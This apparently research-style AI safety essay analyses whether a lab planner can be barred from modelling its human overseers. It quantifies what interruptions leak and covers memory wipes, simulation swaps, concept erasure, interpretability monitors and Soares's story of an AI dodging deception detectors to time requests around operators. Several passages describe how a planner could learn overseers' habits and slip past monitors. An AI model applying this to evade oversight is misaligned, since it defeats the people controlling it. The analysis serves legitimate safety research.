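Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and *Thoughts on Human Models* states its argument about audits in these terms. For the laboratory, let h be whether a step is hazardous and s whether operators stop it. Their mutual information is

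I(h; s) = Σ P(h, s) log₂ [ P(h, s) / (P(h) P(s)) ].

The fraction is how often two things happen together divided by how often they would coincide by chance. Hazardous steps that end in an interruption are 0.8% of the log. If interruptions were unrelated to hazard, the figure would be 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The fraction is therefore 16, and its base-2 logarithm is 4, so this combination contributes 0.008 × 4 = 0.032 bits. The other three combinations contribute −0.0045, −0.0100 and +0.0109, for a total of about 0.028 bits per step.

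Each step adds on average 0.028 bits of evidence that interruptions depend on hazard. After about 700 steps, which contain about seven interruptions, the planner has 20 bits, enough to offset odds of a million to one. This agrees with the earlier calculation from the interruptions alone. A planner that doesn't know the rates in advance needs somewhat longer.

If operators interrupted steps at random, every ratio would be 1, so every logarithm would be 0. The planner could still learn that 1% of its steps stop early, but it would learn nothing about what its overseers consider dangerous, however long it ran.

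Developers might try to hide the pattern by adding random interruptions. Suppose a computer also stops 5% of all steps at random. The laboratory then has about six times as many interruptions, but the mutual information only falls to 0.009 bits per step, so the planner needs about 2,200 steps instead of 700. To remove the pattern completely, the computer would have to stop 16% of harmless steps, the same rate at which operators stop hazardous ones, which would mean about 1,600 interruptions in 10,000 steps instead of 100. If operators chose which hazardous steps to stop by looking at the pressure, the interruptions would still reveal something about it.

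### Correction needs a pattern

To keep interruptions from revealing their rule, overseers must therefore be equally likely to interrupt the planner whatever it does, but then they stop harmless actions as often as harmful ones. If some actions are more likely to be stopped than others, the planner can learn which, because it knows what it did.

Basing the decision to interrupt on something the planner cannot see, such as a camera image, does not help. The interruptions can correct the planner's actions only if the image depends on those actions, in which case the interruptions depend on them too.

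Uninformative interruptions still have some uses. A planner that shuts down every Friday regardless of its behaviour has at most a week to do damage. Developers can then study the log and build a changed planner for Monday. Some information about them enters the new design, but the amount can be small. If they choose one of 1,000 candidate planners, their choice carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The hazard pattern alone gives the laboratory planner about 284 bits over 10,000 steps. However, nobody can correct a dangerous heating on a Tuesday without revealing some information to the planner.

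Developers can also control which rule the planner discovers. Suppose an automatic interlock halts every heating above a fixed pressure, before an operator has any reason to. The planner can find the threshold within about ten heatings, but it learns only about a valve. Operators then step in only for dangers the engineers did not foresee, where human judgement matters most, so the planner has far fewer examples of that judgement to learn from.

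The dilemma is less of a problem for the ban than it may seem, because the overseers' rule reveals little about their minds. Even if the planner learns the rule, the ban can still limit what it knows about minds, but it cannot guarantee that the planner will never discover any sign of oversight.

### Wiping the planner's memory

The remaining option is to let operators respond to danger but hide their responses from the part of the planner that learns. Developers could do this by wiping its memory after every run. In a 50-step run, the interruptions carry about 1.4 bits of information about hazard, which on average multiplies the odds by less than three, so the planner would never collect the 20 bits.

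It would also never learn chemistry from experience. To make progress, developers would have to carry the results over from run to run but leave out the interruptions. Evidence of earlier runs also remains in the laboratory. Half-heated samples stay on the shelf, and a planner that labels its samples for later use may leave itself information that the wipe was meant to remove.

Hiding only the button works even less well. Riedl and Harrison (2017) point out in *Enter the Matrix* that a learning agent may lock a door by chance and find that its runs last longer and earn more reward. It can then learn to keep the door locked without knowing there is a button on the other side.

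### Deleting interrupted runs

Developers could instead keep the planner's memory and delete every interrupted run from it. Whether this distorts the remaining data depends on why operators interrupted those runs. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that their method of discarding interrupted data is unbiased when, for a given situation and action, the chance of an interruption does not depend on the outcome.

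Rain in the warehouse example meets this condition. A wet day doesn't change what a finished trip would have earned, so the dry days give the right value for fetching a box. Laboratory operators break the condition if they watch the gauge and stop the heatings that are about to burst a vessel. The share of bursts in the edited log is

P(burst | recorded) = P(burst and not interrupted) / P(not interrupted) = 0 / 0.84 = 0.

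Bursts have disappeared from the planner's world. As before, a good sample is worth 10 points, a burst vessel costs 20, and a safer route is worth 9. The hazardous route then looks like this:

| What would have happened to the interrupted heatings | True value if nobody interrupts | Value in the edited log |
|---|---|---|
| They would have gone as well as the others | 10 | 10 |
| They would have burst the vessel | 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 20 = 5.2 | 10 |

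In the second case, the planner should take the safer route, but the edited log makes the hazardous one look better. The planner would have chosen correctly from the complete log, where the interrupted samples count as worthless and the hazardous route averages 8.4. Deleting the evidence of the operators' caution therefore gives the planner a reason to run more of the heatings they want to stop.

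*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives an abstract example of the same reversal. Ignoring discounting, one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3. Whenever the agent enters a certain bad state, it is interrupted and the whole episode is dropped from its data. The worse action then seems worth 2/3, so the agent prefers it and enters the bad state more often. The bias persists even if interruption in that state is very likely rather than certain.

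Operators could avoid it by judging each plan before the heating starts. Their decision would then depend on the planned step, not its outcome, so the runs they allowed would still give accurate results for that step. But they could not respond to surprises during the run. If they rejected a plan every time, the planner would also have no data on that plan's effects.

A planner that remembers ordering 500 hazardous heatings but finds only 420 results could tell that runs are missing. If developers also deleted its memory of the orders, it could still detect the missing runs using its physical model. Suppose the model predicts that 16% of these heatings should reach a dangerous pressure, and the log contains none that did. If no runs were missing, the chance of this would be 3% after 20 recorded heatings and less than one in a million after 80.

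A planner that relies on accurate physics has a strong reason to investigate the gap in the log, and a gap that follows danger so closely is almost as informative as the interruptions that developers deleted. The gap does not prove that anyone edited the log, since the planner could also explain it by an error in its own model, or by a power cut that stops the logging equipment whenever the pressure gets too high.

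### Replacing the interruption with a simulation

Riedl and Harrison proposed filling the gap with a simulation of the agent's task. When someone presses their button, software disconnects the agent from its robot body and connects it to the simulation, where it continues to work and earn reward while people move the real robot to safety. If the agent cannot tell the difference, it never associates the button with losing reward.

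Returning the agent to the real world is the difficult part, because the robot may have moved. One copy of the agent therefore steers the robot back to work without learning, while another keeps learning in the simulation. The learning copy takes over only once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has seen.

Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small grid. The agent earned 10 points for each step on a blue cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere, over trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated person walked around and occasionally pressed the button. With an ordinary button, the agent learned to make a short detour to disable it and scored 9,945. With the simulation, it left the button alone and scored 9,967, the maximum, although its body had spent 263 steps away from the blue cell or on the way back. When the agent returned to its body immediately after an interruption,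 it scored 9,758, and in a slightly different layout it learned to disable the button.

The agent in these tests used Q-learning, which has no model of which state follows each action, so it could not detect that a sudden change of place was unexpected. Riedl and Harrison expected an agent with such a model to treat rare jumps as noise. That is plausible if the jumps are random. But in the laboratory, the jumps would follow 16% of hazardous steps and 0.2% of others, so they would carry the same 0.028 bits of information per step as the interruptions they replaced.

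The laboratory has another problem, because it exists to measure things that nobody can yet predict. To fill in an interrupted run, the simulation would have to invent the conductivity of a new compound. The planner would probably measure a different value when it later repeated the experiment. Developers could mark the invented result as unreliable, but that would again tell the planner which runs were unusual. If a simulation could predict the conductivity correctly, there would be little need to run the experiment.

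Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their method works in general, and they assume the agent cannot inspect or change the circuits that switch it over. A planner that programs its own robot arms might be able to do both.

### Whether a restricted planner is worth building

Restricting a planner to domains without people also rules out much of the work that people want done. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that it is unclear how to put such a system to good use. Somebody has to turn a vague wish into an exact goal that doesn't mention people, and explicit goals tend to leave out things that people care about. Even a system that could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom would not by itself produce a better future. Kumar and Garrabrant add that thinking as humans do may be the best way to perform some tasks.

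The first difficulty varies a great deal between tasks. A meter can measure conductivity and a proof checker can verify a proof, so for these tasks developers need only specify the target and check that nothing important is missing. A ban on modelling humans therefore does little to hinder a materials laboratory. It greatly hinders the design of a mass transit system, because the system has to suit its passengers and the planner needs at least some information about them.

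Narrow systems already make valuable scientific predictions without human models, in domains where such models would add little. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, and information about who reads its predictions would not improve them. Aurora makes useful forecasts from atmospheric and ocean data, even if a few of its variables contain traces of traffic. Neither system is a planner, so their success does not show that a system without human models could decide for itself what to investigate.

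In their 2021 conversation, Rohin Shah and Garrabrant also disagreed about how far this could go. Shah accepted AlphaFold as an example of superhuman science without human modelling, but doubted that a system could be trained that way to reason well about science in general. He thought learning general reasoning from people would be much easier than rediscovering it through something like evolution. Garrabrant was less sure that a system would have so much to learn from human decision-making, and thought developers could use what they know about good decisions without copying how people make them.

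Developments since then mostly support Shah. By 2026 the most capable AI systems for research were language models, and even the self-driving laboratory for solid ionic conductors used them. A developer who excludes human text from a planner gives up the easiest known source of general reasoning, and competitors who keep it will probably have a more capable planner. This is a strong objection to applying the ban to all advanced AI, but a much weaker one to using restricted planners for particular dangerous tasks, where designers might accept slower discoveries in return for a system that is bad at deceiving people.

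Feedback, like data, can teach a planner about people. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that a system trained only on its results can learn much less about people than one whose trainers also judge how it reached them. For a physics system, Shah guessed that judging the process might multiply the human information tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. In sales or marketing it would make little difference, because the task already involves so much information about people. But overseers could also use feedback on the process to discourage a planner from reaching good results by dangerous methods, and they lose that influence if only a conductivity meter scores the planner.

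Developers could also combine the two kinds of system. A language model could talk to the staff and turn their request into a numerical target, and a planner without human data could search for compounds that meet it. The search would use no human model, but the laboratory as a whole would contain a very good one. This is safe only if the target carries little information about people and the language model has no reason to help the planner avoid its overseers.

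## Forbidding human models inside the planner

A planner that works with real equipment will notice when its work is interrupted, so developers who want to keep the ban on modelling humans have to limit how it represents those interruptions, as in a behaviorist genie.

### Two ways to build the limit

Arbital outlines two designs. In the first, the system learns freely and may rewrite itself, but it detects when a modelling problem is about to become one about minds and passes it to an approved class of models. For example, it would pass the question "why did this heating stop?" to a module that can only count interruptions. In the second, the system can't improve itself, and programmers know every algorithm it uses and shape its abilities so that it is poor at modelling people.

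The design that reroutes problems needs an approved class of human models that are clearly too simple to be conscious. It also needs a "nonperson predicate", a test certifying that a computation is not a person. The test has to cover every hypothesis the system might consider and resist loopholes, but still pass enough harmless computations for the system to work. Above all, developers need a reliable way to tell whenever the system is modelling a human, including, according to Arbital, when it is modelling something else that humans partly affect.

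Human choices affect nearly everything in a laboratory, including the size of the furnace, the purity of the solvent and how long the ether has been on the shelf. If the test flags all of these, the planner has to rely on models that are too crude for most of its chemistry. If the test flags only the interruptions, the planner can still learn about people from the rest. According to Arbital, distant civilisations should be easier to exclude, because no aliens are visible and leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the model.

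If programmers know the system's algorithms, human monitors could approve each new subject before the system models it. Arbital warns that this would take a great deal of vigilance if the system tried to open a new subject involving humans every second. If each check took one minute, a day's 86,400 requests would occupy 180 people working eight-hour shifts. An automatic check that missed one request in a thousand would let through about 86 a day. The design also fits neural networks badly, because training finds their algorithms and programmers usually don't know what those algorithms are.

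### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how an AI could be very good at predicting everything except what is inside your basement. Most facts are linked to many others. A freezer there raises the electricity bill, and a leak raises the water bill. To predict the bills, the AI would probably build something that is not technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose, such as "an unexplained load that never switches off".

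Yudkowsky's other example is a good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. Hiding that one fact would damage a good deal of the mathematician's ordinary arithmetic. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so anyone who knows how to cast out nines can see that it is divisible by 9. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) also shows that 333 is not prime. The mathematician couldn't count the primes between 330 and 340 either, since getting the correct total of two (331 and 337) requires ruling out 333.

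We can measure how much a substitute for the banned operator model would improve the planner's predictions in the laboratory. Suppose again that a cautious operator stops 30% of hazardous steps, a relaxed one stops 2%, and each is on duty half the time. A planner that always predicts 16% needs an average of 0.634 bits to encode the outcome of a hazardous step. A planner that predicts 30% or 2%, depending on who is on duty, needs 0.511 bits, which saves about 61 bits over 500 hazardous steps. The saving would be somewhat smaller if the planner had to infer the period from recent steps, but training that rewards accurate predictions would still favour a variable such as "strict period". The planner would then have a variable that switches on when the cautious operator arrives, even though its developers had banned any model of the operators.

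Another substitute would be more dangerous. If interruptions follow the gauge's reading rather than the true pressure, a planner that predicts them from the reading has a very small model of what operators believe, even if none of its variables is labelled "belief". If it also had variables for the hour of the shift and the time since the last alarm, it could predict that an operator will become careless after a quiet night.

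Yudkowsky adds that a partial exclusion may be enough. Developers would exclude a subject for a practical reason, which may not require the planner to be completely ignorant of that subject and predict everything else perfectly. In the laboratory, they could allow one interruption rate for each kind of step and no finer detail. The planner would lose the 61 bits and schedule long series of heatings less well, but it would know as much chemistry as before. It could still avoid steps that operators often stop, but it couldn't wait for the relaxed operator's shift.

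This limit works only if the planner doesn't rebuild the finer pattern elsewhere. A planner that can redesign itself must also keep the limit in each redesign, even though removing it would improve its predictions. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to make an exclusion stable in this way.

### How general skills can restore a forbidden one

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) tells a detailed story about such a failure. An AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a human-run biology laboratory. Training against deception has given it internal detectors that shut down any thought that might lead to deception, including thoughts about operators reviewing its instructions. Operators take longer to review long instructions and discard some of them. The developers have kept the discarded cases out of the AI's memory, as work on safe interruptibility suggested. The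 AI therefore sees only delays that grow faster than the length of its instructions, and it calculates that its next batch has more than a 1% chance of blocking the laboratory for 200 years.

The AI can't ask how to avoid review, but it can still study an obstacle. It discovers that delays depend on the length and novelty of the instructions, and on the style of the operators' questions that day. Then its detectors trigger and the work stalls. Another part of the AI notices this and tries a general method that has solved other problems, which is to translate the problem into an abstract graph and search for a solution there. Some points in the graph represent operators, and weights on the connections represent how carefully they check. The search returns a plan to wait for a particular weekday and first send about a dozen small requests. The detectors don't react, because they have never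 had to work on graphs. Extending them to graphs might make the AI worse at strategy games and network routing.

Soares calls the story implausible and overly specific, but uses it to argue more generally that as long as deceiving the operators would serve an AI's goals, an AI that is good at exploiting useful facts may come to exploit this one in a way that no detector catches. Developers can train an AI to avoid a topic without making it much less capable, but training it not to recombine its skills in new ways would severely limit what it can do. Good behaviour in an early system is therefore weak evidence about how a more capable one will behave.

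The graph is a substitute human model, since it represents each operator as a point and a few numbers. But Soares's AI already has a description of its operators to translate into the graph, and it deals with them every day. A planner that has only a table of rates has much less information from which to build such a model. The story is therefore a stronger objection to suppressing a planner's thoughts about people it already knows about than to keeping that knowledge out of the planner.

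Soares leaves open the possibility that the problem can be solved. Developers could make deception useless to the AI, much as utility indifference is meant to make resisting shutdown useless. Or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when it starts combining its skills to deceive.

### Erasing a concept from a neural network

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Information about a concept may be spread across many of these numbers, and the network has no separate file of human models that developers could delete. Researchers look for a concept by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the activations.

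In adversarial removal, a probe learns to detect the concept while the network learns to defeat the probe and still do its main task. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that the removal is often incomplete and that the networks can be difficult to train.

Mathematicians can say much more about linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. Their method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It replaces each list of activations x with

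r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

Here E[x] is the average over all inputs. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues tested concept erasure on a language model's activations for short biographies. After they erased gender, linear probes predicted it no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing a concept that the network relies on did far more damage. When they erased parts of speech at every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, erasing parts of speech raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 it would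 get by predicting from word frequency alone. If a planner relied on its concept of an agent as heavily as these models rely on parts of speech, erasing that concept would ruin its planning.

A more flexible probe can also detect the concept even when the averages are equal. Suppose one activation is 0 when nobody is watching, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability when an operator is watching. Its average is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't help a linear probe, but a probe that squares it is always right.

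He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a large gap of this kind in practice. They used LEACE to erase attributes from four image models' activations for photographs of faces, and tested whether probes could still detect them. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random image with the attribute above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new images, linear probes scored about 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

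More recent methods try to defeat nonlinear probes as well. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, brought the accuracy of such probes close to chance, but only by keeping fewer dimensions of the activations. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to encode the activations, with a penalty if the code depends on the concept, and another to reconstruct the activations from the code and the concept's value. On the biographies, professions could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy when gender probes were at about chance, compared with 61% for the better version of Akbari and colleagues' method.

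Simai and colleagues prove that their erasure is perfect if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, but training on a limited sample does not guarantee either. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents another method with a guarantee, but the method requires knowing the distribution of the activations, which may be hard to estimate from a small sample.

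Encouragingly, Akbari and colleagues found that erasure did less damage in more capable language models, whose activations separate concepts better. But Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless developers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to store the concept in a completely nonlinear way. If a substitute human model made a planner more accurate, training would push the planner to do this.

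### When the concept is tied to the task

The proof by Simai and colleagues also assumes that the concept is independent of everything developers want to keep. In the laboratory, "an operator will stop this step" is closely correlated with "this step is hazardous", which is information the planner needs.

A study by He and colleagues examined a similar case in chest X-rays. They wanted activations that are useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung but don't reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. They proved that erasing a concept associated with the diagnosis across all images either removes the part of the diagnosis that linear probes can read or leaves linear traces of the concept among images with the same diagnosis.

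In their experiment, LEACE considerably reduced a linear probe's score for the diagnosis, from 0.91 to 0.73. It still left traces of the tubes, which other probes could detect with a score of 0.77 among images with the same diagnosis.

The association is almost as strong in the laboratory, where about 80% of interrupted steps are hazardous, compared with 4% of other steps. If developers erased everything that predicts an interruption, they would also erase much of what the planner knows about danger.

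The alternative from He and colleagues erases only the information about the tube in the activations that the diagnosis doesn't already imply. The diagnosis score recovered to 0.87, and the score for detecting tubes stayed at 0.77. A planner treated this way could keep whatever follows from a step's hazard and lose only the linear traces of anything else about its operators. This is close to the partial exclusion Yudkowsky had in mind, but it makes the planner more useful without making it any more ignorant.

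All these methods need labelled examples. Researchers know the gender of each person in the biographies and which X-rays show a tube. To enforce a ban on human models, somebody would have to label the planner's activations by whether it was modelling a person, so erasure depends on the same reliable test that Arbital's design requires.

### Testing for knowledge without supplying it

Even with good labels, it would be hard to tell whether the planner knows what people are like. A comment under Christiano's 2021 post describes most proposals as a game in which a model computes something, an adversary tries to extract facts about a forbidden subject from it, and training changes the model until the adversary fails. The game measures the model's knowledge only if the adversary doesn't already have those facts.

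Gender in a set of biographies meets this condition, because it varies from one biography to the next and the adversary can't know it in advance. General facts about people don't vary like this. If an adversary trained on questions about people answers that they get tired at night, it may have read this from the planner's activations or learned it from its own training. Developers can't rerun all of training in worlds where people are different. They could limit the adversary's time or computing power so that it can't learn about people itself, but the planner might then hide its knowledge from an adversary that weak.

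Developers could test for facts that vary, such as which operator is on duty. They could also simulate a thousand laboratories, give the overseers in each one random habits, and see whether an adversary can read those habits from the planner's activations. An adversary that relied only on its general knowledge would do no better than chance. But this test could not detect whether the planner had learned things that are true of all real people.

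### Thoughts about physics and thoughts about people

Garrabrant argues that the ban would make monitoring easier because overseers would only have to detect whether a system is thinking about humans. In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant guessed that, after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to distinguish very advanced thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans. But Garrabrant saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about humans in order to help them from one that thinks about them in order to manipulate them.

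Suppose a detector of thoughts about people wrongly flags 0.1% of thoughts about physics. Over 10,000 planning steps, a planner that obeys the ban would set off about ten false alerts, and engineers could investigate each one. An assistant that works with people thinks about them constantly, so the same detector would flag almost every step. Its overseers would need a detector of manipulation instead, and if that wrongly flagged 5% of honest thoughts, they would get about 500 false alerts over the same number of steps.

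Shah agreed that overseers have a harder task when a system's work is close to manipulation, but was much more optimistic that they could manage it. Shah expected them to combine several methods, including examining the network's concepts and checking what it would have done in other situations. Garrabrant also conceded, against the argument, that a system that doesn't learn from people how to reason may have thoughts so alien that overseers find them harder to interpret.

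In the discussion that followed, a member of the audience asked about reasoning about agents in general. A system that knows nothing about humans might still attack whatever agent controls its box. Garrabrant thought that this kind of reasoning was already dangerous, though less so than reasoning about humans, and worried that a system might need it to do anything very powerful. In that case, many plans for safe AI without human models would fail. Shah thought that anyone who tried to avoid human models should probably forbid reasoning about agents as well.

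A ban on modelling humans would be difficult to apply to the laboratory planner, because the planner could use the same routine to choose its own actions and to predict its operator's. A monitor couldn't simply raise an alarm whenever the routine ran. It would have to check whose actions the routine was working out, and the calculation of how best to prevent a burst vessel could be almost the same in either case.

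### What overseers can detect in late 2026

Overseers can learn a lot about today's language models by reading their written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already uses some in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

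One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic also used to look for unspoken awareness of tests. A copy of the model describes an activation in English, and a second network tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), autoencoders for three Claude models recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. That figure measures how closely the reconstructions match the original activations, not whether the descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

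In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these descriptions reveal knowledge missing from a model's output. Overseers would need this to find a hidden model of humans. The autoencoders improved on every test early in training but got worse on some with prolonged training. Descriptions from the improved versions also contained fewer false claims.

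Another tool, the activation oracle, lets overseers ask questions such as whether the model is thinking about an operator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles often give vague or invented answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the text that the model was reading and infer the answer from it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes particular concepts that an oracle may fail to report even though they are present in the activations. An oracle that reports no thoughts about operators is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

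Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. A lens like this could detect a language model representing its operators while it worked on a chemistry problem.

A planner under a strict ban would be much harder to inspect with these tools. The activation oracle and the part of the autoencoder that writes descriptions are both adapted copies of the model they examine. Their output is in English, which a planner trained without human text would never have learned. Other researchers have proposed a shared network that describes activations, with an adapter for each model, but someone would still have to teach the adapter what the planner's activations mean.

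A probe can work on a planner that has no language, but building one requires examples of the planner modelling people, and a successful ban would leave none. Developers could train a twin of the planner on data about people and build the probe from the twin's activations. But the twin would have learned about people from descriptions, while the planner under the ban would have built its model of them from interruptions and gauge readings, and might store it in a form that the probe can't detect.
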